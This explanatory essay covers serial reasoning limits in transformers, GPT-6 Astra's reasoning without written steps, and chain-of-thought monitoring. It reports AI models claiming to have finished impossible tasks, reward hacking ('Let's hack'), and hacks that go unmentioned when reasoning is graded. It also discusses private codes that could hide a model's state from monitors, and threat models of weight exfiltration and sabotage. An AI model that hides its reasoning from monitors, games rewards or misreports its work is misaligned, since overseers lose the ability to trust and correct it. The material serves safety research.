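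Training improves a network gradually by following small reductions in its error, but in this problem there are almost none to follow. Weights that solve the problem exist and are simple, since the network only has to count how many of the right ten switches are on.

Abbe and colleagues measure this obstacle by a task's globality degree. It is the smallest number *k* of input positions that together tell a model something about the answer. If *S* is a set of *k* positions, *X*[*S*] the tokens there and *Y* the answer, the requirement is

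$$I\left(X[S],\ \hat{P}_X;\ Y\right) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant *c*, where *I* is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. The term $\hat{P}_X$ stands for the number of times each token occurs in the input, which the definition provides for free. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer, trained from random weights, can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. They call the negative half of this the globality barrier.

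The main example is a graph that consists of either one ring of 2*n* points or two separate rings of *n* points each. The model gets the list of links and has to predict whether two given points are connected. In the single ring, these points are always opposite each other. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*.

In their experiments, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. A model with 10 million parameters couldn't learn the task for rings of seven points, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. The problem was probably not a lack of depth, because this graph has only 14 points and three rounds of doubling the length of known paths would connect opposite points. For a variant with one or three rings, Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails as the graphs grow, under technical assumptions that include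 random initial weights and attention in both directions.

The barrier doesn't explain every failure on parity. The parity of the whole input depends only on the number of 1s, which the definition already provides. By this measure the task should be easy, but trained transformers often struggle with it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation that fits better: transformers have trouble learning functions whose value changes when almost any single bit flips.

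### Writing helps if the model learns what to write

Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to models that can write a polynomial number of tokens but aren't trained on what those tokens should be. Such a model still can't learn the ring task efficiently, because it would have to discover a useful intermediate step and how to use it at the same time.

Training on worked steps can remove the obstacle. In the safe example, the model could learn to write whether the number of relevant switches is odd after one switch, then after two, and so on. Each new token depends on only one earlier token and one switch, so the model can learn each step separately. The small models trained by Feng and colleagues and by Li and colleagues learned their tasks this way.

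Writing out intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that a model will handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues got the best results when they forced each step to depend only on the question and the previous state, a format they call an inductive scratchpad. With this format, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits handled 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one input format extended the range from 10 digits to 18, and another from 4 to 26. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for parity works at any length, so even these models fall well short of what is theoretically possible.

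The assumption of random initial weights matters a lot for today's large models, because a language model trained on millions of worked solutions has already learned many useful intermediate steps before reinforcement learning begins. The barrier may therefore be a better guide to what such a model can't learn from its pretraining text than to what it can learn afterwards.

### Why a model can seem to beat the limits

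A model can answer a seemingly serial problem correctly without writing out the steps, for several reasons that don't conflict with the theory. One is that the problem may be short. If a network needs three layers per step, as in the earlier example of the cups, 64 layers are enough for 21 steps, which is more than most school problems require.

The model may also have stored the result. A person who knows that 2¹⁰ is 1,024 doesn't need to double a number ten times. Stored answers probably explain part of the high direct scores on the multiple-choice tests. In 2018, no system did significantly better than chance, about 25%, on ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush's models scored between 82% and 95% without reasoning, but their training data may well have included the questions.

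To check whether the models had memorized GSM8K answers, Kurtulush tested the same models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the questions but keeps the calculations. Writing out a chain of thought still raised all three models' scores by between 60 and 65 points, so memorization doesn't explain most of the benefit. But Qwen-32B's score when answering directly fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, while its score with a chain of thought fell by only 3.6 points, so it had probably memorized some of the original answers.

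Statistical shortcuts can also produce good scores. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a path connects two points in a random graph with 24 points and 24 links. It soon got more than 80% right. However, points with many links are more likely to be connected to others, and further tests suggested that the model was relying on such clues instead of following paths. The researchers therefore designed the ring task, where counting links doesn't help because every point has exactly two.

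### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

The serial steps in an ordinary task are hard to count, so researchers also use a measure based on how long tasks take people. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. To estimate it, researchers take a set of tasks with known human completion times, have the model answer each one immediately, and find the completion time at which its success rate crosses 50%. If a model solves 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of fifteen-minute tasks, its time horizon is four minutes.

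Time horizons can be used to compare models with different architectures, including secret ones. But they measure task length in minutes of human work, not serial steps. A person might spend ten minutes searching a long document for a name, which attention can do in one step. A short piece of mental arithmetic could require a longer chain of dependent operations. A model's time horizon can also rise because the model has learned more facts or better shortcuts, without doing more serial steps.

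### What improves reasoning without written steps

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) examined how model size affects how easy a model is to monitor. Larger models do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning could take place in activations instead of text. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. When two models were about equally capable, a smaller one that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI trained each model only once, and at least one didn't fit the trend well.

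*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a later OpenAI study, covered more parts of the training process. It used two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: its ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and its ability to control what its chain of thought contains (controllability).

The two measures responded to different changes. Reasoning without written steps improved with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining, before further training) and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

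That is a less optimistic conclusion than OpenAI's a year earlier. In 2025, OpenAI reported, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might reduce it. Both findings can be true, because a model that can control its reasoning text doesn't necessarily use this ability to hide anything.

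The link with perplexity makes sense given how researchers measure it. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p\left(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model makes each prediction in one forward pass and can't write notes first. Suppose a program in the test text contains a calculation and then its result. To predict the result well, the model has to do the calculation within a single pass or know the answer already. Log-perplexity is thus partly a test of reasoning without written steps, although much of it reflects knowledge of vocabulary, style and facts.

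OpenAI now publishes perplexity figures for its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and for shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

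Log-perplexity has recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The lines show a fall of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news's summary of his post. At the recent rate, log-perplexity would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range.

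### Does lower perplexity cause longer time horizons?

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how well the finished models solve problems without a chain of thought. In the post, draganover asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

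Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest of the post, gives an estimated no-CoT time horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) for an internal OpenAI model and says the trend would reach an hour in 2027. Because the range is wide, the date is uncertain even if the trend continues.

Testing this from outside a company is difficult because users can't always switch off a model's reasoning. According to Barlark, the post's analysis leaves out Claude models that reasoned in more than 10% of their answers and counts any remaining answer that used reasoning as wrong. The second rule can only understate a model's ability. The analysis also includes 25 open-weight models, so the correlation doesn't depend on one company's data.

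A correlation across models can't establish that lower perplexity improves direct answers. Newer models usually have lower perplexity, but they also tend to be larger and to have had more training after the base model was finished, and either difference could also improve direct answers. However, the way perplexity is measured gives an independent reason to expect a causal link, which makes the correlation more convincing.

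draganover argues that architectural changes, as well as lower perplexity, can improve reasoning without written steps. The main example is GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, which scores well above the trend for earlier models. If draganover is right, limiting improvements in perplexity would not be enough to limit this ability, because a developer could still add loops.

### What a longer time horizon says about the theorems

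These gains don't contradict the proof that a single forward pass stays within TC0. The proof concerns one fixed network and inputs of unlimited length, while the trend compares different networks on tasks of limited length. Each new model can have a higher limit than the last and still have one. For example, by the formula Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their depth experiments, a list of 10,000 shuffles is far too long for 24 layers, but 48 layers would be enough.

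Tests of finite length can't confirm the theorem, either. A model that fails on 50 swaps may have too few layers, or training may not have found the right weights. To find out which, researchers can train the same network differently, or add layers and see whether the limit moves as the theory predicts. The theory predicts a logarithmic relationship between depth and the list's length, so the fit to that curve is better evidence for it than any single failure.

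A constant-factor gain still changes how much a model has to write. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 steps that must be done in sequence, with no shortcut. A model that can do five steps per pass needs about 200 passes and has to write about 200 results. A successor that can do ten per pass needs about 100. Both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the task, as the theory requires, but the successor leaves out half of the intermediate results the older model wrote. On an eight-step task, the successor can answer immediately, while the older model has to write something first.

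## What did GPT-6 Astra show about reasoning without written steps?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Yet OpenAI says the model's network is about as deep as that of GPT-4, from 2023. If both are true, depth alone can't explain the improvement.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that Astra used recurrent depth, or looping. According to the article, the technique improved the model's performance but also meant that Astra would reveal less of its "thinking". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted a day later, says the article also reported that the approach resembled that of Huginn, the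 looped model by Geiping and colleagues, and that OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible.

Kahn (2026) collected the objections in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to find out what had happened.

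Pachocki replied within hours that the "computation graph" of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

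Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later, whether Astra's hidden reasoning was above the earlier trend, and whether the design would make much greater depth a natural choice for future models.

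### What OpenAI has confirmed

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's system card |
| It is a looped transformer | The Information's report |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information's report and Kahn's article |
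| It runs three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be* |
| Its loops share a cache | Speculation |

Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping, which would confirm that the model loops. But Pachocki's statement was only about depth, and Raschka wrote after the release that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the design. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but points out that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

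The statement about depth is also imprecise. It doesn't specify how OpenAI counts depth or whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer, which makes an enormous difference if loops share a cache. For Gemma 3 1B, one definition of opaque serial depth gives more than twice the figure of the other, so the counting method alone could account for a factor of two unless OpenAI counted both of its models the same way.

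OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a decline in monitorability. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations "show decreases" for Astra. According to Raschka, the card mostly associates the decline with shorter and less informative chains of thought.

Shorter chains of thought don't prove that reasoning has moved into the activations. Raschka compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna, a smaller model that writes 80% more tokens for similar results. Sol may make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, and the same could be true of Astra. Tests that allow no written reasoning provide better evidence.

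### The UK AI Security Institute's estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. On December 2, 2026, it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

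One of these properties is how little a model can do without writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the institute's figures, which measure the difficulty of a mathematics problem by how long a strong competition student takes to solve it. Without written working, Astra solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way take the student about 6 minutes.

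*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post describing a separate set of tests, reports that the institute's September estimate was 30 minutes. The difference between 30 and 40 minutes matters little, since either figure is at least five times the earlier maximum. But both estimates come from mathematics alone, where models have improved especially fast.

### A test suite that had become too easy

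The forum post's team had published a study called Think Fast in June 2026, with data on models released since 2019. Its median forecast was that no-CoT time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September the team ran Astra on 37 of the study's tests. On 31 of them the model answers with a single token, and on the other six it writes a longer answer without reasoning first.

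| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| N-hop lookup: up to ten lookups in a row | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1: abstract patterns | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond: advanced science questions | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The team concluded that Astra had improved most on tasks that require serial reasoning. This is broadly right, but its score rose only a little on sudoku, which takes many steps, and a lot on the science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge.

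These scores are hard to convert into a time horizon. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the tests, and the suite has few long tasks, so the fitted curve is nearly flat and crosses 50% far outside most of the data. For the single-token tests, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound.

To get a usable estimate, the team added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. With only three imaginary tests, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes. When the team instead left out the tests that had become too easy, the estimate was 9 minutes, which is probably too low because this removes Astra's best results. The team's judgment is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

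The upper end of the range comes from the team's judgment, not measurement, because it assumes that Astra would fail very long tasks. That assumption is plausible, since Astra already fails most sudokus. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also slightly uneven, because Astra received a different instruction, to answer from "immediate recall", and gave one answer per question instead of eight. The raw scores are therefore better evidence of a jump than any single estimate in minutes.

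### Questions that chain facts together

The mathematics results made Subramani suspect that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. To rule this out, Subramani wrote new questions that require several facts in a row and told the models to answer immediately. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered all 24 prompts at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

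In one group of questions, the model has to identify the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number matches that count. The harder versions don't name the capital, so the model has to work out which city it is first.

| Starting point of the question | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital | 100 | 30 |
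| The river on which it lies | 70 | 0 |
| Another city on that river | 62 | 4 |
| A famous physicist born in that city | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the physicist is Albert Einstein. His birthplace is well known, but having to recall it as well cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. This suggests that the model is limited by how many facts it must recall one after another, as well as by how obscure they are. But this is only one group of questions, and asking the same question 50 times doesn't show how the model would do on others of the same length.

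Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four or five steps when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, but neither could decode a message from a single example of the cipher.

Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer most of the questions that Astra gets wrong. A model's time horizon depends heavily on the type of task, so a model with a horizon of 40 minutes in mathematics can still fail at a two-minute question.

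### Long calculations and the shortcuts in them

LatentMathBench tests longer chains of steps that need no stored facts. Each problem is a randomly generated program with four variables, *a* to *d*, that start as small whole numbers. Each line changes one variable, for example by subtracting *d* from *b*, and the model must state the final value of one of them without writing anything else.

The developer measured how many lines a model could handle before it got half the answers wrong. Astra's limit was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The GPT-4 comparison is especially useful because Pachocki used GPT-4 as the reference point for depth.

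The developer then found that Astra could predict the results of some long tests without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this possible because they produce some results much more often than others. For example, multiplying by zero makes all earlier steps irrelevant, and dividing small whole numbers a few times usually leaves 0 or 1.

Two new versions of the test avoid these operations. One uses only swaps, like the cup game, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. Any result remains possible after each of these steps, so guessing is much harder. All the models scored lower, but Astra still got about three times as far as any other model.

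Even the new versions don't measure serial depth directly, because a network can combine swaps in pairs. A network that works through the swaps one by one needs three times as many layers to track three times as many swaps. If it combines them in pairs, it needs only about 8 more layers (4.8 × log₂ 3), by the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their small trained models. Astra's lead could therefore come from a little extra depth or from better use of the same depth.

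### What could explain the improvement

Leaked test questions can't explain the results on Subramani's new questions or on randomly generated programs. Hidden written reasoning is also unlikely, because OpenAI's software reported none, and Subramani points out that a model secretly reasoning in text would be unlikely to fail the harder questions. Shortcuts probably explain some of the LatentMathBench results, but removing the most obvious ones only reduced Astra's lead over other models from about fourfold to about threefold.

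Better training almost certainly contributed. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Raschka also thinks that training methods and data matter more than looping. The improvement on science questions fits this view, as does Pachocki and colleagues' finding that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps.

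Subramani objects that greater intelligence isn't an explanation, because some specific mechanism must allow the model to do more steps. The theory suggests that training could produce weights that use the same layers more efficiently, for example by combining steps in pairs where an older model does them one at a time. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened in Astra.

There is also evidence for a change in architecture. Astra is the exception in draganover's comparison of models by perplexity, and Pachocki and colleagues also say that some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps. This is only partly consistent with Pachocki's statement in September that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

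Even doubling the depth might matter. *How concerned should we be* cites an estimate from the Think Fast data that a model's time horizon doubles when its number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. By that estimate, twice the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, which is close to the jump from 6 to 40 minutes. But the estimate was offered with little confidence in the exact number. Deeper models usually differ in other ways too, and repeating the same layers may help less than adding new ones. Pachocki's statement also compares Astra with GPT-4, not with the models that reached 6 minutes.

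Subramani suggests that looping helps because it gives the model repeated access to stored facts. Suppose a model with 60 layers stores its facts about rivers and airports in layers 10 to 20. If it identifies the capital at layer 25, it has already passed the layers that store facts about its airport, and the remaining 35 layers can't retrieve them. A model that runs 30 layers twice has the same depth but reaches those facts again on its second pass. The vector that returns to the early layers also carries far more information than a token would.

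This would explain why each additional recall makes the task so much harder, even when the fact is easy. It also fits the size of the improvement, since if one pass through the layers is enough for two or three recalls, as in Sol, two passes should be enough for four to six. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping barely changed the amount of stored information but improved multi-step mathematics. However, no one has tested the idea on Astra, and an ordinary model could get a similar benefit by storing copies of a fact in several layers.

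Looping seems to improve models only modestly in general. In *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka also describes, looped models needed 7% to 18% less training compute than ordinary ones to predict text equally well. Prediction loss covers much more than serial reasoning, so the gain could still be large on problems with many steps.

The idea that Astra's loops share a cache has the least support, though Pachocki's statement doesn't rule it out. A shared cache normally lengthens the hidden chain only while the model writes, and in most of these tests the model reads a long prompt and answers with a single token or word. Unless Astra processes its prompt one token or one small chunk at a time, a shared cache would give it hardly any extra steps. Tests in which the model writes long meaningless text before its answer would be more informative.

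Think Fast tried something similar by adding meaningless numbers to the prompt. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. The gain was small or absent on most of the other tests, and Astra scored worse on one. These numbers are padding tokens, so part of what Astra can do without written steps probably depends on width rather than depth.

Better training and looping probably both contributed, but outsiders can't determine how much each did. OpenAI could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without.

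### Why a limit on depth predicts so little

The theorems about depth set only an upper limit on what a model can compute without written steps, and GPT-4 may have been far below its limit. If so, a later model of similar depth could improve a great deal without coming near the limit, as Astra apparently did.

The limit is also very high. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking five objects uses 77 layers to handle 262,144 steps, and doubling the layers would raise that to about 137 billion. For a problem that a network can split up this way, a difference in depth "within a factor of two" can mean a difference in task length of a factor of half a million.

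*How concerned should we be* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. They agreed that a limit on depth rules out very little unless it is very low, and Irving called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". That may be too strong for tasks whose steps can't run in parallel, since doubling the depth at most doubles the number of such steps a model can do. But few people know which real tasks are of this type, and a model may find a shortcut that its developers haven't thought of.

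The measurements show that Astra's hidden reasoning is clearly above the earlier trend, which answers one of Greenblatt's questions. They don't show whether OpenAI can increase the number of loops. Huginn's developers rarely used 64 loops in training, but the finished model could still use that many effectively. If Astra's number of loops is also adjustable, a test at today's number is weak evidence of what the same weights could do with more.

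## If a model must write its reasoning down, can a monitor read it?

GPT-6 Astra solves some 40-minute mathematics problems without written steps, but it can't solve most sudokus that way. When a model has to write to solve a problem, people and programs can read what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this. It recommends chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors, which are automated systems, usually other language models, that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The software can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

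Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard tasks need long serial computation.
2. In an ordinary transformer, a long serial computation must pass through emitted text.
3. That text keeps its ordinary meaning.
4. Therefore, a reader can follow the model's reasoning on hard tasks.

To conclude that a monitor will catch the worst behavior, we must also assume that such behavior involves hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, but they call it an open question.

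A model may write its reasoning down because it has to (necessity) or only because it tends to (propensity). A person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, but someone who mutters while looking for their keys could search in silence. Propensity also helps a monitor, but it could disappear with training or when the model knows someone is reading. Necessity is more reliable because a model that stops writing can no longer do the task.

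### Which tasks force a model to write

A "hard" task here has to mean one that needs many serial steps, which is different from one that people find hard. So how long a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether a model has to write its reasoning down.

The claim about emitted text has a firmer basis because it follows from the design of an ordinary transformer, which forces a long enough chain of steps to pass through text. Theorists need conjectures only to claim that a particular task has no shortcut.

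But the claim holds only for ordinary transformers. A model that feeds its internal vectors back in as input can have a far greater opaque serial depth, and Korbak and colleagues list such designs among the main threats to monitoring. What counts as "long enough" also depends on how much a model can do in one pass. That amount has grown as pretraining has improved, and as it grows, fewer tasks require a model to write its reasoning down.

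### Harm that takes few steps

An agent with permission to approve payments can approve a fraudulent one with a single tool call. This doesn't require a plan, and the decision may fit easily into one forward pass.

Korbak and colleagues reply that the most severe harms probably do require planning. Their examples are a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers and a model sabotaging a project, both while avoiding detection. This reply gets weaker as people trust AI systems with more important tasks, because a single bad action can do more damage. For harm that takes few steps, a monitor must rely on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down, or on the action itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

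A set of OpenAI tests gives some evidence for this distinction. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks they could not complete, for example because every tool call failed or the image they had to describe was missing. Some models claimed to have done the work anyway. Telling this lie takes no complicated reasoning, and in some cases the chain of thought contained no sign of it. For more demanding misbehavior, such as sabotaging a code repository while doing another job, the only cases they found that the monitor missed seemed to come from wrong labels in the tests. They describe their search as a moderate effort, so they may have overlooked some real misses.

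### Text that carries state without explaining it

According to the theorems, a model must write down enough information to continue, but it doesn't have to use words that a person would understand. In the five-object problem, a model can write one of 120 tokens after each swap, one for each possible order. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways to assign the tokens to the orders, and a model trained to use any one of them would do equally well. A reader who didn't know the assignment couldn't tell from a token which order it stood for.

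Readable text can also be incomplete. A bookkeeping agent might write out every balance correctly and never mention why it paid one supplier before another. It needs the balances for its next step, but it may not need the reason again once it has made that choice. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on a hard task, the visible part of the reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

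Their reply to the problem of private codes is the natural-language prior. During pretraining, a model learns to use words as people do, and it tends to keep using them that way in its chain of thought. The research on learnability gives another reason to expect this. Abbe and colleagues proved that training can fail when a model has to invent useful intermediate steps and learn to use them at the same time. A model developing a completely new code would have a similar problem, since it would have to learn both to write the code and to read it, whereas it can already write and read English. However, the proof doesn't rule out a gradual change in the language, with each small change still understandable to the model.

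A monitor can use an incomplete chain of thought if the text contains enough to predict the behavior that matters, such as whether the agent is cheating. Guan and colleagues therefore measure this property, which they call monitorability, instead of faithfulness, which is how accurately a chain of thought describes the computation that produced the answer.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

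Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

To score a monitor, testers need to know what the agent really did. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

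| Type | How testers know what happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They compare the agent's behavior with and without a change to the prompt | The prompt says that a professor chose answer D |
| Process | Experts list the known ways to reach the right answer | A physics problem that requires the Lorentz factor or an equivalent |
| Outcome-property | The result reveals the behavior | A program passes tests that no honest program could pass |

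The score is called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag a case that lacks the property. A monitor that flips a coin scores TPR × TNR = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 99% of runs, but its g-mean² is 0. A monitor that catches 8 of the 10 cheating runs and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If another agent cheats in half of its runs and the monitor has the same two rates, the score is still 0.72. Researchers can use g-mean² to compare results across models that misbehave at different rates, which accuracy doesn't allow.

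Interventions need a special rule, because a model may pick the suggested answer for its own reasons. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the professor's hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets a full TPR score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers. This threshold is lenient, because the hint's true share can be higher. A model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four answers also picks D 85% of the time, but the hint is responsible for 94% of its D answers.

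In process evaluations, the testers look only at correct answers and use only the TPR. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model took a different route, since it may have used the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. The monitor did much better when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answers, and it generally did best when it saw everything. Results varied a lot between tests. OpenAI noted when it published the work that scores were very low on one set, which uses real anecdotes to check whether a model sides with the user out of politeness.

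Scores generally rose with the length of the chain of thought, including when the same model ran at different levels of reasoning effort. This is consistent with the model moving more of its computation into text, but a longer chain is also more likely to include relevant information that the model didn't need to write down.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which might have helped OpenAI's agents in the comparison with other companies' models. An agent and a monitor from the same company may write in similar ways, which would make the agent's text easier for the monitor to interpret.

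Developers can use the effect of length by running a smaller model at high reasoning effort instead of a larger one at low effort. In OpenAI's comparison of model sizes, this generally gave much better monitorability for a slight loss of capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The smaller model also uses more computation because it writes many more tokens, and the comparison leaves out how long users would wait.

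The theory may explain this tradeoff, since a model with fewer layers has to write down its results more often. But OpenAI's larger models were wider as well as deeper and had more pretraining, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

A monitor can also get more text by asking the model a follow-up question. In another experiment, researchers waited until a model had finished its answer, then asked it something such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. Giving the monitor the new chain of thought raised its scores, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving it only the model's reply helped less. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with users but reveal more in their chains of thought. A developer can save compute by asking follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious.

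Monitorability can improve during reinforcement learning without anyone aiming for it, which some researchers call a "free gift." *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability. This need not contradict the argument from necessity, because the paper's main measure was whether a monitor could detect the effect of a change to the prompt, such as an added hint. A model can follow a hint in very few serial steps, however hard the question is, so it never has to write about the hint. The result does show that a long solution to a hard problem doesn't necessarily reveal everything that influenced the answer.

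### How training can change what the text reveals

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. Korbak and colleagues explain that this training treats the chain of thought much like activations. It doesn't reward the chain of thought for looking good, so the text can contain plans that the model would not put in its answer. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But the training doesn't reward readability either. If developers also penalize length, a model may learn to compress its reasoning, because ordinary English is far from the most compact way to record a calculation.

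OpenAI's 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability is based on two training runs. In these runs, Guan and colleagues saw monitorability rise at the start and then mostly stay level, though it dipped considerably in the middle of one run. The changes largely followed the number of reasoning tokens.

Rewarding or punishing the text itself is riskier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run where the training signal depended partly on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score) increased by 26% in the solutions during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader had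 no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the change.

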